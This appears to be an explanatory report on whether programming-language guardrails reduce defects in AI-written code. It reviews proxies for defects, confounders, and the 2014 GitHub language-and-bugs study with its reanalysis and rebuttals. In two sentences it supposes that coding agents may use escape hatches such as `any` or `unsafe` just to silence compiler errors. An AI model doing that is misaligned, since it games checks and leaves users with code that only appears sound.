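# Measuring whether language-level guardrails make AI-written code safer

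## What counts as a guardrail, a defect and a harm

A guardrail is a rule in a programming language or its tools that rejects or stops some class of mistake, whoever wrote the code. Rust's compiler rejects programs that could use memory after giving it back to the system. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, rejects code that treats text as a number. Many engineers now argue that AI systems should write in languages like these, since AI makes a lot of mistakes and a compiler finds some of them within seconds at almost no cost. That is plausible, but it leaves open how many of the mistakes that hurt people are the kind a compiler finds.

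The question has become pressing because coding agents now write so much new code. A coding agent is an AI model that writes code, runs tools such as compilers and tests, reads the output and tries again. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) on the hosting site GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In an outside count, Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, found visible signs of an agent in 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests. Neither figure measures code quality, and some gap between them is expected because agents do not always leave a visible sign.

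The people who direct these agents can also choose the language more freely than before. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had two agents build 34 chess programs across 17 languages, including COBOL and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The agents produced a working program in every language, though a typical one cost an estimated $2 to $30 in a mainstream language and $60 to $480 in the harder ones. Companies are already switching languages. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port to 800,000 lines of Rust that GitHub could not have afforded before agents. Anthropic has moved its Messages API, the interface through which other software reaches its models, from Python to Rust. In an article about that move, *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in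 AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, Smith (2026) concludes that generating code is becoming easier than proving it works.

### Kinds of guardrail and when they act

The most familiar guardrail is the type checker, a program that examines code before it runs and rejects any that uses a value in a way its type forbids. The type may be declared in the code or inferred by the checker. Java, Rust and TypeScript check types by default, but in Python this check is optional.

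Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, such as freed memory or memory past the end of a buffer. Languages prevent the use of freed memory in two main ways. Most use garbage collection, which frees memory while the program runs, once no part of the program can reach it. Rust uses ownership, in which each value has a single owner. The compiler inserts code that frees the value when its owner goes away, and it rejects any code that might use the value afterwards. Languages prevent reads past the end of a buffer with bounds checks, which compare each position with the buffer's length at run time and stop the program if the position is too large. In production, this turns a possible data leak into a crash, which is usually better, though users still see an outage.

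Type checking and memory safety are separate properties. C has static types but is not memory-safe. SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities*, drawing on US government guidance, lists Python as memory-safe, along with Rust, Go, Java, C#, Swift and Ruby. Yet Python will run code that contains a type error until it reaches the faulty line.

Other guardrails come from tools around the language. A linter scans source code for suspicious patterns without running it. A sanitizer is a compiler option that adds checks to a program, so that a test run halts on a fault such as an illegal memory access. Sanitizers slow programs down, so teams mostly use them in testing, where they can find faults only on the paths that the tests run. The newest guardrail, type-constrained generation, acts earlier, while the model is still writing. The model produces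 code a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment from a ranked list of candidates, and type-constrained generation removes any candidate that could not lead to well-typed code.

A toolchain is the compiler, type checker, linter, sanitizers and build settings that a team uses with a language. Comparing two languages in practice means comparing two toolchains, and C with every warning and sanitizer switched on is rather different from C without them.

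Most guardrails also come with an escape hatch, a feature that switches the guardrail off locally. Rust has `unsafe`, which marks a block of code where the programmer becomes responsible for some of the safety checks the compiler normally does. TypeScript has `any`, a type that allows almost any operation. Programmers need these features for real work, but a person or an AI can also use them just to make an error message go away.

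Even without an escape hatch, a checker can let through the kind of mistake it looks for. A checker is sound if the code it accepts cannot make the mistakes it claims to exclude, and TypeScript's designers gave up some soundness for convenience. In an example from TypeScript's documentation, one function passes an unspecified quantity of numbers to a second function. The checker lets the second function expect exactly two. If only one arrives, the other is `undefined`, a missing value, although the checker has recorded it as a number.

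### Three mistakes in an online shop

Suppose a shop's website stores the quantity of kettles in a customer's basket, and a button adds one more. The quantity came from a web form, so it is the text `"3"`, not the number 3. In JavaScript, the plus sign joins text together, so `"3" + 1` gives `"31"` and the customer gets 31 kettles. In TypeScript, the type checker reports an error if the code passes `"3"` to a function that declares its quantity to be a number, so the programmer learns of the mistake before anyone runs the code. If the programmer has given the form's value the type `any`, the checker reports no error and the customer still gets 31 kettles.

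Suppose part of the shop's server is written in C, and the code frees the memory that holds an order, then reads the order's total a few lines later. The types are all correct, since the variable is still a pointer to an order, but by then the same memory may hold another customer's data. Rust's compiler rejects the later read. In Java or Python this can't happen, because the garbage collector keeps the order for as long as the code can reach it. A C programmer could still find the fault with a sanitizer if a test runs those lines.

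Finally, the shop lets customers cancel an order by sending its number. The code looks up order 1042 and cancels it without checking that it belongs to the customer who sent the request, so anyone can cancel strangers' orders by trying other numbers. Every value has the right type and every memory access is legal, so the program would compile in any language. A designer could make the compiler enforce the check by writing a cancel function that accepts only a special type, `OwnedOrder`, which only the ownership check can produce. But the designer would have to think of the permission check first, and this bug comes from forgetting it.

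### From compiler error to harm

A defect is a fault in code that makes it behave otherwise than intended. Nobody can count defects directly, because nobody knows about all of them, so researchers use a defect proxy: something countable that stands in for defects. Proxies sit at very different distances from harm, and one can picture them as rungs of a ladder:

1. **Compiler error.** The toolchain rejects the code and the author tries again, often within seconds.
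2. **Failed test.** The code runs, and a test shows that it does the wrong thing.
3. **Fixed bug.** Someone notices a fault after the code has joined the project, and records a repair. Researchers look for these bug-fixing commits, often by searching the messages that programmers attach to their changes for words such as "fix".
4. **Vulnerability.** The defect is one that an attacker can use.
5. **Harm.** Somebody actually loses money, data, time or safety.

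An improvement on one rung can be much smaller on the next. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a month, 60 of them type errors and 40 logic errors, and the project's tests would catch 58 of the type errors and 22 of the logic errors. Without a type checker, the tests catch 80 mistakes and 20 reach users. With one, the compiler stops all 60 type errors, the tests catch 22 logic errors, and 18 mistakes reach users. The number of mistakes the tests catch falls by almost three-quarters, but the number that reach users falls by a tenth. The checker saves the agent some work, but the tests would have caught 58 of the 60 type errors a little later.

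These numbers are invented, but research on type-constrained generation shows a similar gap. *The Compiler Is the Cheapest Eval You'll Ever Run* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports second-hand that the technique cut compilation errors by more than half and raised functional correctness by 3.5 to 5.5%.

People often confuse one of these categories with another. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) cites a finding that 94% of the compilation errors in AI-generated code were type-check failures, then invites readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away". The post is light-hearted, but it does treat compilation errors as if they were all failures. Code that does not compile never reaches users, and the share of type errors among compiler errors doesn't show their share among the faults that do. Compiler errors are also a poor basis for comparing languages, because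 a stricter compiler reports more of them for the same code.

The other rungs also have problems. A test can pass on wrong code, a problem noted in the literature that *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Bug-fixing commits depend on somebody noticing the bug, so a team that looks harder for bugs will seem to have worse code. They also miss whatever an agent repaired before recording its work. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives these missed repairs as the reason why bug fixes rose less in TypeScript than in Python when a company switched to a weaker model. Some proxies barely measure defects. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI code by counting warnings from linters and similar tools, and in Python it attributes 64,279 "defects" to one model for a single warning, `too-few-public-methods`.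 That warning means that a class, a bundle of data and functions, offers few functions to the rest of the program, which may still work perfectly.

When measuring harm, the severity of defects matters more than their number. A vulnerability in a tool that runs on one person's laptop may never hurt anyone, while a missing permission check in a busy online shop could do more damage than all the other defects in its code combined.

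### Confounders, and ways to check a study

Suppose the choice between two languages, Strict and Loose, has no effect on bugs. In either language, a simple project has 2 bugs and a hard one has 20. Programmers prefer Strict for simple work, so 80 of 100 Strict projects are simple and 20 are hard, while 20 of 100 Loose projects are simple and 80 are hard. The Strict projects then have 560 bugs in total and the Loose projects have 1,640, and a researcher who compared these totals might wrongly conclude that Strict cuts bugs by about two-thirds.

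Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the choice of language and the number of defects, so it can look like an effect of the language. Comparing simple projects with simple ones and hard with hard makes the gap disappear, but this only works for confounders that somebody thought of and measured. Age is a likely confounder in real data. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* that mature projects such as Linux dominate older languages such as C.

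Agents bring confounders of their own. Acher and Jézéquel list six obstacles to ranking languages by their chess programs: how well the model has mastered each language, chance differences between sessions, the computing platform, the budget, the way the agents benchmarked their work, and the tendency of certain features to go with certain languages. (Chance is strictly speaking noise, but with one or two sessions per language it can pass for an effect just as easily.)

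Berger and colleagues, who re-examined a much-cited 2014 study of languages and bugs on GitHub, distinguish three ways of checking a result. A repetition uses the same data and methods, and should give the same numbers. A reanalysis uses the same data but changes the analysis, to see whether the conclusion holds under reasonable alternatives. A reproduction is an independent experiment with new data.

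A repetition of the Strict and Loose comparison would succeed, returning 560 and 1,640 again. A reanalysis that separated simple projects from hard ones would reveal the error. A reproduction on 200 new projects would probably find the same false gap if programmers elsewhere also prefer Strict for simple work. New data may therefore not help much unless the study design accounts for project difficulty.

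### Three questions that people run together

Claims about guardrails usually answer one of these questions and get quoted in support of another:

- Does the guardrail remove a class of error?
- Does it reduce total harm?
- Does it do so when the author is an AI?

Two US agencies released joint guidance on memory-safe languages in June 2025, but described it differently. CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, says in *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) that adopting such languages is the most comprehensive mitigation against "this class of vulnerabilities". The NSA, the signals intelligence agency, says in its press release (2025) that adopting them "will directly improve software security for all". Reasoning about how the languages work can partly settle CISA's claim, because it concerns one class of error, and field evidence such as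 Rust's record in Android can serve as a check. The NSA's claim is about software security overall, so it needs evidence about everything else that might change at the same time.

Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, now ships Rust replacements for basic commands such as `cp` and `rm`. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) counts 44 security advisories for these tools, none of them for memory bugs. That fits the claim that Rust prevents memory bugs, but it does not show whether users are safer. A rewrite can introduce faults that had been fixed in the old code over decades, and a fair comparison would need a count for the old tools under equal scrutiny. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, is open to Rust but says, according to Botmonster Tech, that it will not fix logic errors.

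Total harm also depends on how much code people ship. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* argues that stronger safety rails let people hand more work to automation. If a guardrail cut harmful defects per line by a third and its users then shipped twice as much code, total harm would go up by a third.

Evidence about human programmers may not carry over to AI. An agent will read error messages and retry for as long as its budget lasts, which should make a strict compiler more useful to it than to a tired person. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that with Rust "if it compiles it's ~correct". Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, sees some truth in that, but in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026) he also describes agents whose first few tests look great and whose next result makes no sense, because the agent misunderstood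 the logic he wanted. A type checker helps little with that kind of mistake. Agents may also use escape hatches more readily than people do, or write worse code in languages that were less common in their training data.

How much a guardrail can help AI authors therefore depends on which mistakes they make. Functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, are among the most frequently reported in the 126 studies that Gao and colleagues reviewed, and many of them don't stop the program from compiling or running. This research leans heavily towards Python, which almost half of the studies looked at, compared with 3% for TypeScript.

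## The 2014 GitHub study of languages and bugs, and its reanalysis

Programmers argued about which languages lead to fewer bugs long before coding agents existed, mostly from personal experience. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) counted bug fixes in 729 open-source projects in 17 languages and reported a small advantage for languages with stricter type systems. Five years later, Berger's group re-examined the data and rejected most of the findings. The two groups then published rebuttals of each other, and a third team reanalyzed the data with a different kind of statistics. People wrote all the code in the study, but researchers now count bugs in agents' code the same way.

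### How the study counted bugs

For each language, Ray and colleagues took the 50 GitHub projects with the most stars, which users give to projects that interest them. They dropped any project with fewer than 28 commits (recorded changes to the code), which left 729 projects and about 1.58 million commits. They identified the language of each changed file by its extension, so a change to a `.py` file counted as Python.

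To find the bug fixes, they searched the message attached to each commit for nine words: error, bug, fix, issue, mistake, incorrect, fault, defect and flaw. A commit counted as a bug fix if its message contained any of these, and about 566,000 did. Reading every message by hand was out of the question. At two minutes a commit, the average that Berger and colleagues report for professional programmers, it would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. (They write 23 months, which looks like a slip.)

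### The regression

Projects differ enormously in size, so raw counts would mostly show which languages have the biggest projects. Ray and colleagues dealt with this by regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors fixed. Each observation was one language within one project, so a project in three languages gave three observations. For each observation, the model is:

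```
fixes ~ NegativeBinomial(μ, θ)

log μ = β0 + β1·log(commits) + β2·log(age) + β3·log(size)
           + β4·log(developers) + L
```

Here `fixes` is the number of bug-fixing commits, and μ is the number the model expects. The negative binomial distribution fits these counts better than the usual starting point, the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (Furia, Torkar and Feldt, 2021) reports a mean of 501 fixes in this dataset and a variance of about 15 million. The negative binomial's variance is μ + μ²/θ, so it can be much larger than the mean. When θ is small, two projects with the same expected count can have very different actual counts.

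β0 is the starting level, and the next four terms adjust for the project's number of commits, age, lines added and number of contributors. Because both sides of the equation are logarithms, each of these four coefficients acts as an exponent. If β1 is close to 1, doubling the commits roughly doubles the expected bug fixes, which is what one would guess. The 2014 paper gives 2.26, which would mean almost five times as many fixes. This figure was too high because the code mixed base-10 and natural logarithms. Dividing 2.26 by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, gives 0.98, and Berger and colleagues got 0.97 when they ran the model with natural logarithms throughout.

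L is the language's coefficient, measured from the average over all the languages in the data, and e^L is the multiplier on the number of bug fixes. For C++, L was 0.23, and e^0.23 is 1.26, so a C++ project would have about 5 bug fixes where a project in an average language would have 4. For Haskell, L was −0.23, which gives about 3.2 fixes.

Ray and colleagues found statistically significant coefficients for 11 languages. C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had more bug fixes than average, while TypeScript, Clojure, Haskell, Ruby and Scala had fewer. "Significant" here means a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of seeing a coefficient at least this far from zero if the language made no difference.

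They then grouped the languages by their properties and concluded that functional languages, which build programs mainly from functions that transform values, had fewer bug fixes than the others. Languages that combined weak typing with manual memory management had more.

Ray and colleagues call these effects small. They measured them by deviance, the distance between a model's predictions and the data. Language accounted for 243 of about 38,500 units, or 0.6%, and the number of commits for 96%. But a project with more commits will have more bug-fixing commits, so this comparison understates the importance of language. Of the 1,540 units left over after commits, language accounted for 16%, more than age, size and number of developers combined. The shares also depend on the order in which the variables enter the model, as shown in an online copy of the replicators' analysis, Nextjournal's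 *Reproducing "A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub"*.

### How an association became a cause

A regression on projects whose developers chose the language can show only an association. Ray and colleagues warn in their abstract that the effects might come from something else, such as certain personality types preferring strict functional languages. In the same abstract, they report that strong typing is "modestly better than weak typing". They republished the study in a leading computing magazine as *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (2017). They kept the warning in the abstract, but they conclude that "functional languages are better than procedural languages".

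Most readers took the 2014 study to show that the choice of language affects how many bugs code has. Berger and colleagues sorted the papers that cited it and found that about 90 mentioned it in passing or discussed its methods. Of the 30 that discussed its results, 4 described an association and 26 wrote as if the language caused the difference. The study's original authors wrote two of those 26. The press also made the causal claim, and Computerworld opened its report with "Language design makes a difference in software quality". Jan Vitek, one of the replicators, told the blog Shape of Code that they had gone to so much trouble because the whole field was coming to believe the conclusions.

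### Faults in the data

The replicators received 3.45 gigabytes of processed data and 696 lines of code from the original team. Their rerun of the main analysis largely reproduced the published results, but ten languages were significant instead of eleven. They attributed the difference, which concerned PHP, to a probable reporting error. The published coefficients did come from the data, but the data itself had problems.

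TypeScript is the clearest case and the most relevant to guardrails. Its 2014 coefficient was −0.43, meaning 35% fewer bug fixes than average, the best result of any language. But the top three projects on the study's TypeScript list were bitcoin, litecoin and qBittorrent, which are C++ programs. Such programs store translated menus and messages in files ending in `.ts`, the extension TypeScript uses. The blogger Dan Luu noticed this in 2014, as Hillel Wayne recounts in Computer Things' *Science Turf War* (2019). Translation files rarely need bug fixes, so counting them as TypeScript made the language look very reliable.

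Berger and colleagues found a "TypeScript" commit from 2003, years before the language existed. Only 16 of the 41 TypeScript projects they checked contained any TypeScript, and the three largest of those held only type declarations, not code that runs. They removed the language from the analysis. Ray and colleagues had already corrected the classification for the 2017 version, where the coefficient moved from −0.43 to 0.15 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also noticed that programmers in the remaining projects used `any`, which opts out of type checking, for about half of their variables, so even a clean estimate would have described TypeScript without much of its guardrail.

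The study counted some C++ bugs against JavaScript. Google's V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, is mostly C++, but the dataset held 2,907 JavaScript commits from V8 and only 7 in C++. The JavaScript commits were tests that programmers had added after fixing faults in the C++ code, so Berger and colleagues removed V8 from the data. The study missed C++ commits because it counted only files ending in `.cpp`, although C++ code also appears in files ending in `.cc`, `.cxx` and several other extensions. It also left out header files, which contain a good deal of C and C++ code.

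Some commits appeared more than once in the dataset. Programmers often start a new project by copying an old one together with its history, and 33 projects shared commits with another. Of these, 18 were bitcoin or its relatives, such as litecoin and namecoin. Any bug that bitcoin's programmers fixed before the copying counted again in each copy. Duplicates made up just under 2% of all commits, but about 9% of C++ commits and nearly 15% of Scala commits.

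Berger and colleagues also compared 423 projects with their full histories on GitHub and found that the study had left out 106,000 commits, about a fifth of the total. For Perl the share was 80%. They saw no pattern in a random sample of the missing commits and did not try to repair the omission. According to Nextjournal's copy of the analysis, the data also included 148 projects that the study never used, 101 of which had enough commits to qualify.

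The number of developers was also wrong. The version control system Git records both the author of a change and the committer, the person who added it to the project. Ray and colleagues counted 29,000 committers, but there were 47,000 authors. Committer counts are a poor way to adjust for how many people write a project's code. Linus Torvalds, for example, was the committer for 73,038 changes to Linux but wrote 11,343 of them.

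The results for groups of languages are harder to judge. Ray and colleagues classed Scala as functional, though its users freely mix functional and conventional code, and they classed Objective-C as a language with manual memory management, though it manages part of its memory automatically. Berger and colleagues moved several languages into other groups, and the results for two of the five groups they could compare changed between significant and not significant. The functional groups still had fewer bug fixes. Reasonable people can classify these languages differently, so this is more a dispute about definitions than an error, but the results for "functional languages" or "weak typing" depend on the classification used.

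Cleaning removed about 6% of the data and left 708 projects with 1.4 million commits. It eliminated TypeScript and halved JavaScript's coefficient, but most other coefficients barely changed. C++ stayed at 0.23 and Clojure went from −0.29 to −0.31. The data had more problems than readers of the 2014 paper would have expected, but those problems do not explain most of the pattern in its results.

### How many of the fixes fixed bugs

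The keyword search was a bigger problem. Berger and colleagues took 20 projects at random and, from each, 10 commits that the study had labelled as bug fixes and 10 that it had not. Ten professional programmers judged whether each commit fixed a bug, with three reviewing each commit and the majority deciding. They found that 36% of the commits labelled as fixes did not fix a bug, while 11% of the unlabelled commits did fix one.

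The search labeled some commits as bug fixes by mistake. It matched strings of letters even inside longer words, so it counted "Add lazyness to infix operators" as a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix". It also mislabeled commits with the messages "better error messages" and "tabs to spaces formatting fixes".

After cleaning, 37 of every 100 commits were labeled as bug fixes. About 24 of those (64%) were real fixes, as were about 7 (11%) of the 63 unlabeled commits. This gives a corrected total of about 31 in 100, so the study overcounted fixes by roughly a fifth. Its search also missed more than a fifth of the real fixes, because 7 of the 31 had no label.

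Correcting for these errors also shrinks the differences between languages. If a share p of a language's commits has the label, the real share is 0.64p + 0.11(1 − p), or 0.11 + 0.53p. In the 2014 data, 40% of C++ commits and 21% of Clojure commits had the label, so C++ seems to have 1.9 times the rate of Clojure. The formula turns 40% into 32% and 21% into 22%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.45.

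This assumes that the search makes the same mistakes in every language, which is probably false. In DesignPatternsPHP, a collection of teaching examples, 80% of the fix labels were wrong, against 10% in a project called tengine. The programmers of gocode, a Go tool, tend to write that they "close" an issue, so the search missed many of their fixes. If habits like these vary by language community, differences in how people write commit messages will look like differences in bugs, and a formula with a single error rate cannot correct for that.

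### Sixteen tests at once

Testing many languages at once also makes false positives more likely. With a significance cutoff of 0.05, a language that makes no difference has a 5% chance of appearing significant. The regression tests 16 language coefficients. If none of the languages made any difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%.

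The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. Berger and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.01, so a language's p-value had to be below 0.01/16, or 0.000625, to count as significant. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also discards weak effects that are real. A less strict method is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the findings. At an FDR of 5%, a list of 20 significant results would contain about one false positive.

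However, chance cannot explain the whole result, because sixteen tests at the 0.05 level produce 0.8 false positives on average, and Ray and colleagues had eleven findings. The correction mainly casts doubt on the weak ones, such as PHP and Python, whose p-values were around 0.04 in the cleaned data.

### What remained after the corrections

To allow for wrong labels, Berger and colleagues used the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They built each new dataset by drawing projects at random, allowing repeats, until it reached the original size. To match the error rates from the manual check, they kept a random sample of about 64% of each project's labelled fixes and added a random sample of about 11% of its unlabelled commits. They fitted the regression to 100,000 such datasets and counted a language as significant only if nearly all of its estimates fell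 on the same side of zero.

The table shows the coefficients of the 11 languages from the original claim. A dagger marks each coefficient that the researchers counted as significant. The column for cleaned data has no daggers because the two sides disagree about which coefficients are significant.

| Language | 2014 study | 2017 version | After cleaning | After allowing for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
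| C++ | 0.23† | 0.18† | 0.23 | 0.16† |
| Objective-C | 0.18† | 0.15† | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15† | 0.11† | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| PHP | 0.15† | 0.10† | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Python | 0.10† | 0.08† | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| JavaScript | 0.06† | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ruby | −0.15† | −0.13† | −0.15 | −0.08† |
| Haskell | −0.23† | −0.26† | −0.23 | −0.12† |
| Scala | −0.28† | −0.24† | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Clojure | −0.29† | −0.30† | −0.31 | −0.15† |
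| TypeScript | −0.43† | 0.15 | removed | removed |

Four languages remain. C++ had more bug fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. The coefficient for C++ is 0.16, and e^0.16 is 1.17, so C++ projects had about 17% more bug fixes than average. Clojure's coefficient is −0.15, which gives 0.86, or about 14% fewer. The two coefficients differ by 0.31, and e^0.31 is 1.36, so C++ projects had about 36% more bug fixes than Clojure projects.

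The 36% difference in expected bug fixes between C++ and Clojure is only a rough guide to which of two individual projects will have more. Suppose a project with 1,000 commits in an average language has 300 bug fixes. The model then predicts about 352 in C++ and 258 in Clojure. If θ is 10, a number chosen only for illustration, the variance formula gives a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single project from its average) of about 113 for C++ and 83 for Clojure. Many C++ projects would then have between 239 and 465 bug fixes, and many Clojure projects between 175 and 341. In a random pair with one project of each kind, the Clojure project would have more bug fixes about a quarter of the time.

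The averages are much easier to tell apart. With 100 projects in each language, chance would move the C++ average by only about 11 fixes and the Clojure average by about 8, while the gap between them is 94. Berger and colleagues plotted predictions from the real data for single projects in C++ and Clojure, the languages at the two extremes. They found that the predictions overlapped heavily and concluded that the practical difference is small.

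That argument is fair for someone choosing a language for one project, but less convincing for a company with thousands of projects or a government agency writing guidance, because an average difference of 36% would add up to many bugs. The overlap alone doesn't justify ignoring the effect. A better reason is that nobody knows whether the language caused it.

### The rebuttal and the counter-reply

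Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, argued that the replicators had largely confirmed their work. Their best argument is that, with the FDR correction and a cutoff of 0.05, seven of the nine languages that were significant in the 2017 version stay significant after all the cleaning. The other two, PHP and Python, narrowly miss the cutoff at 0.075. They consider the Bonferroni correction far too strict here and point out that Olga Vitek, the replicators' own statistician, has preferred the FDR in other work.

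They also caught a mistake by Berger and colleagues, who wrote that six of the eleven claims failed after cleaning, even before any correction for multiple tests. In Berger and colleagues' own table, the p-values for C, Objective-C, PHP and Python were between 0.005 and 0.042, all below the original study's threshold of 0.05. Only JavaScript and the deleted TypeScript had dropped out. Wayne, who sides with the replicators, noticed a similar error and traced it to the use of a threshold of 0.005 instead of the original 0.05.

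Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* that the FDR and Bonferroni results differ by one language, Ruby. Both sides are right about the numbers, because they use different cutoffs. With the published p-values and a cutoff of 0.05, seven languages remain significant under the FDR and five under Bonferroni. At 0.01, five and four remain. Much of the disagreement over whether the study "replicated" is about which cutoff to use, and no cutoff is the correct one.

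The dispute over the labels was sharper. Ray, Devanbu and Filkov re-examined 12 commits that they thought the replicators had rejected as bug fixes. They judged 10 of them to be real fixes and therefore doubted the 36% error rate. Wayne looked up the commits in the replicators' file and found that the replicators had also marked all but one as real fixes. The column with the verdicts was hidden when he viewed the file on GitHub, so someone could easily mistake the whole list for rejected commits. In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, Berger and colleagues reviewed the 71 rejected commits, out of 197 labeled as bug fixes, and disagreed with their programmers on only 6. Even if all 6 were real fixes, a third of the labels would still be wrong.

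Ray, Devanbu and Filkov also cited a precision of 84% for their method. That figure comes from a later step, in which they sorted commits already labelled as fixes into types such as memory errors or concurrency errors. It can't show whether those commits fixed bugs, and the replicators have a much stronger case on this point.

The original authors also objected that the replicators had compared their results with the 2014 version of the paper, which a 2017 version had replaced. Berger and colleagues answered that they had asked for the 2017 data, received files with no note about the version, and later worked out that the files were from 2014. They then compared the two versions number by number and found that nearly all the differences came from the TypeScript correction.

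The original authors also argued that duplicates could hardly matter because they made up less than 2% of commits. That would be true if the duplicates were spread evenly across languages, but they were concentrated in a few. The C++ coefficient was still 0.23 both before and after cleaning, so their conclusion held for C++.

Ray, Devanbu and Filkov say that every observational study leaves some influences uncontrolled, and that refusing to do such studies would preserve ignorance. This is reasonable in general, but their study left out many influences. Berger and colleagues found that bug rates tend to fall as a project ages, so a language with many old projects may look safer than it is. A tenth of the developers made half of the commits, so the habits of a few people could be mistaken for properties of a language. Shape of Code suggests that the data really measures how many people use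 the programs in each language, since more users report more bugs, and the regression has no term for users.

The tools that come with a language can also distort the count, because finding more bugs makes the language look worse. In the 2017 version, Ray and colleagues report that 92% of the concurrency bugs in Go were race conditions, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and the result depends on which reaches it first. They think this is probably because Go comes with a tool for finding races.

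### Letting each project differ

The model in the 2014 study assumes that bug fixes grow with commits, age and size in the same way in every language. Berger and colleagues doubted this, since the 25 Perl projects averaged 194 commits each and the 82 C projects averaged 5,451. The model also treats all differences between projects, beyond the four it adjusts for, as random noise. Furia and colleagues tested what happens without these assumptions. They kept the original 2014 data, despite its faults, because they aimed to improve the statistics.

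Their approach was Bayesian. One starts with a prior, a broad range of values that seem possible before looking at the data, and the data narrows it to a posterior, a range of values with a probability attached to each. They built three models. The simplest used only the language, and its predictions were far off. The next was close to the 2014 model. The most detailed one gave each language its own slope for commits, size, age and developers, and gave each project its own starting level:

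```
log μ = (terms for all projects) + (starting level and slopes for the language)
           + (starting level for the project)
```

A model with more terms always fits the data used to build it better, so they compared the models by how well each would predict new data. The most detailed model beat the one like the 2014 model by 172 points on their scale, with a standard error of about 24. Differences between projects therefore contain a lot of information that the four adjustments do not capture.

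In this model, the 95% interval for the language's starting level includes zero for every language except TypeScript. TypeScript's interval is above zero, meaning more bugs, but Furia and colleagues did not trust that result because of the misclassified files. Each language's effect now depends on slopes as well as a starting level, so these intervals alone don't prove that language has no effect.

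The researchers simulated projects that differed only in language. The ranking of languages by number of bugs changed with project size and age. C++ was the most or second most bug-prone language in every scenario except the one with the largest projects, where it did comparatively well. TypeScript had the fewest bugs in large and medium projects but the most in the smallest. The researchers concluded that the data doesn't justify a single ranking.

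Some comparisons were still clear. C# had more bug fixes than C in essentially every simulation on projects like those in the data, and CoffeeScript had more than Go in only about 8.5% of them. The C# result is surprising if guardrails reduce bugs, since C# has memory safety and a stricter type system than C. It could be that C# programmers make more mistakes, that they write "fix" more often, or that their users report more bugs, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

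The project terms are also limited because 64% of the 729 projects appear in the data with only one language. The model cannot compare languages within those projects, so it has to separate the effect of the language from that of the project by comparing them with other projects, which may differ in ways nobody recorded.

### What survived

The association between language and bugs remained for C++, Clojure, Haskell and Ruby after Berger and colleagues cleaned the data and applied their strictest correction, though Furia and colleagues' model gives reason to doubt any fixed ranking. The results for these four languages give little support to the case for type checkers. Haskell has one of the strictest, but Clojure and Ruby check types only as the program runs, and C++, which checks them before the program runs, did worst of the four. The three better languages all have garbage collection,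 but so do Python and JavaScript, which had no advantage.

The proxy, a count of all bug fixes, may be too broad to detect a guardrail's effect. Most bugs, such as connecting to the wrong port on a server, have nothing to do with the language. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* reports that only 5% of the bugs were language-related in two projects that Berger and colleagues examined. If that share held everywhere, a language that prevented all such bugs would have 5% fewer bug fixes than one that prevented none. Clojure's estimated advantage over the average is 14%, so most of it would need another explanation. Two projects are a small sample, but the arithmetic suggests that even an effective guardrail would be hidden by confounders with effects several times larger.

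Ray and colleagues also had a less noticed finding that is more relevant to guardrails. Language mattered more for particular types of bugs than for bugs overall, and C, C++ and Objective-C had more memory errors than other languages. This is expected, since programmers in those languages manage memory by hand. Memory errors were about 5% of the bug fixes.

Berger and colleagues could not check this result. The files they received lacked the code for that part of the study, and when they tried to rebuild the categories, they found fewer than half as many memory bugs as the paper reports. Still, nobody in the dispute has refuted the finding. It compares one class of error in languages with and without protection against it, which is closer to what a guardrail does than the total number of bug fixes is.

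## Experiments with programmers and replays of known bugs

The GitHub study could not separate the effects of the languages from those of the people who chose them. Researchers have tried two designs that avoid comparing unlike projects. In a randomised experiment, they assign programmers to languages at random, so any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance. In a replay, they take a bug that a real project has already fixed, return to the faulty code, and test whether a type checker would have caught the bug. The project, the programmer and the bug stay the same, so only the checker changes.

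### A language built for one experiment

Stefan Hanenberg, of the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, has run a series of experiments on type systems. For the one he published in 2010, he designed a new programming language, Purity, so that no participant would have a head start from already knowing the language. According to Treude (2012), in *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems*, Purity came in two versions that differed only in their type systems. One had static types, which are checked before the program runs, and the other had dynamic types, which are checked only while it is running.

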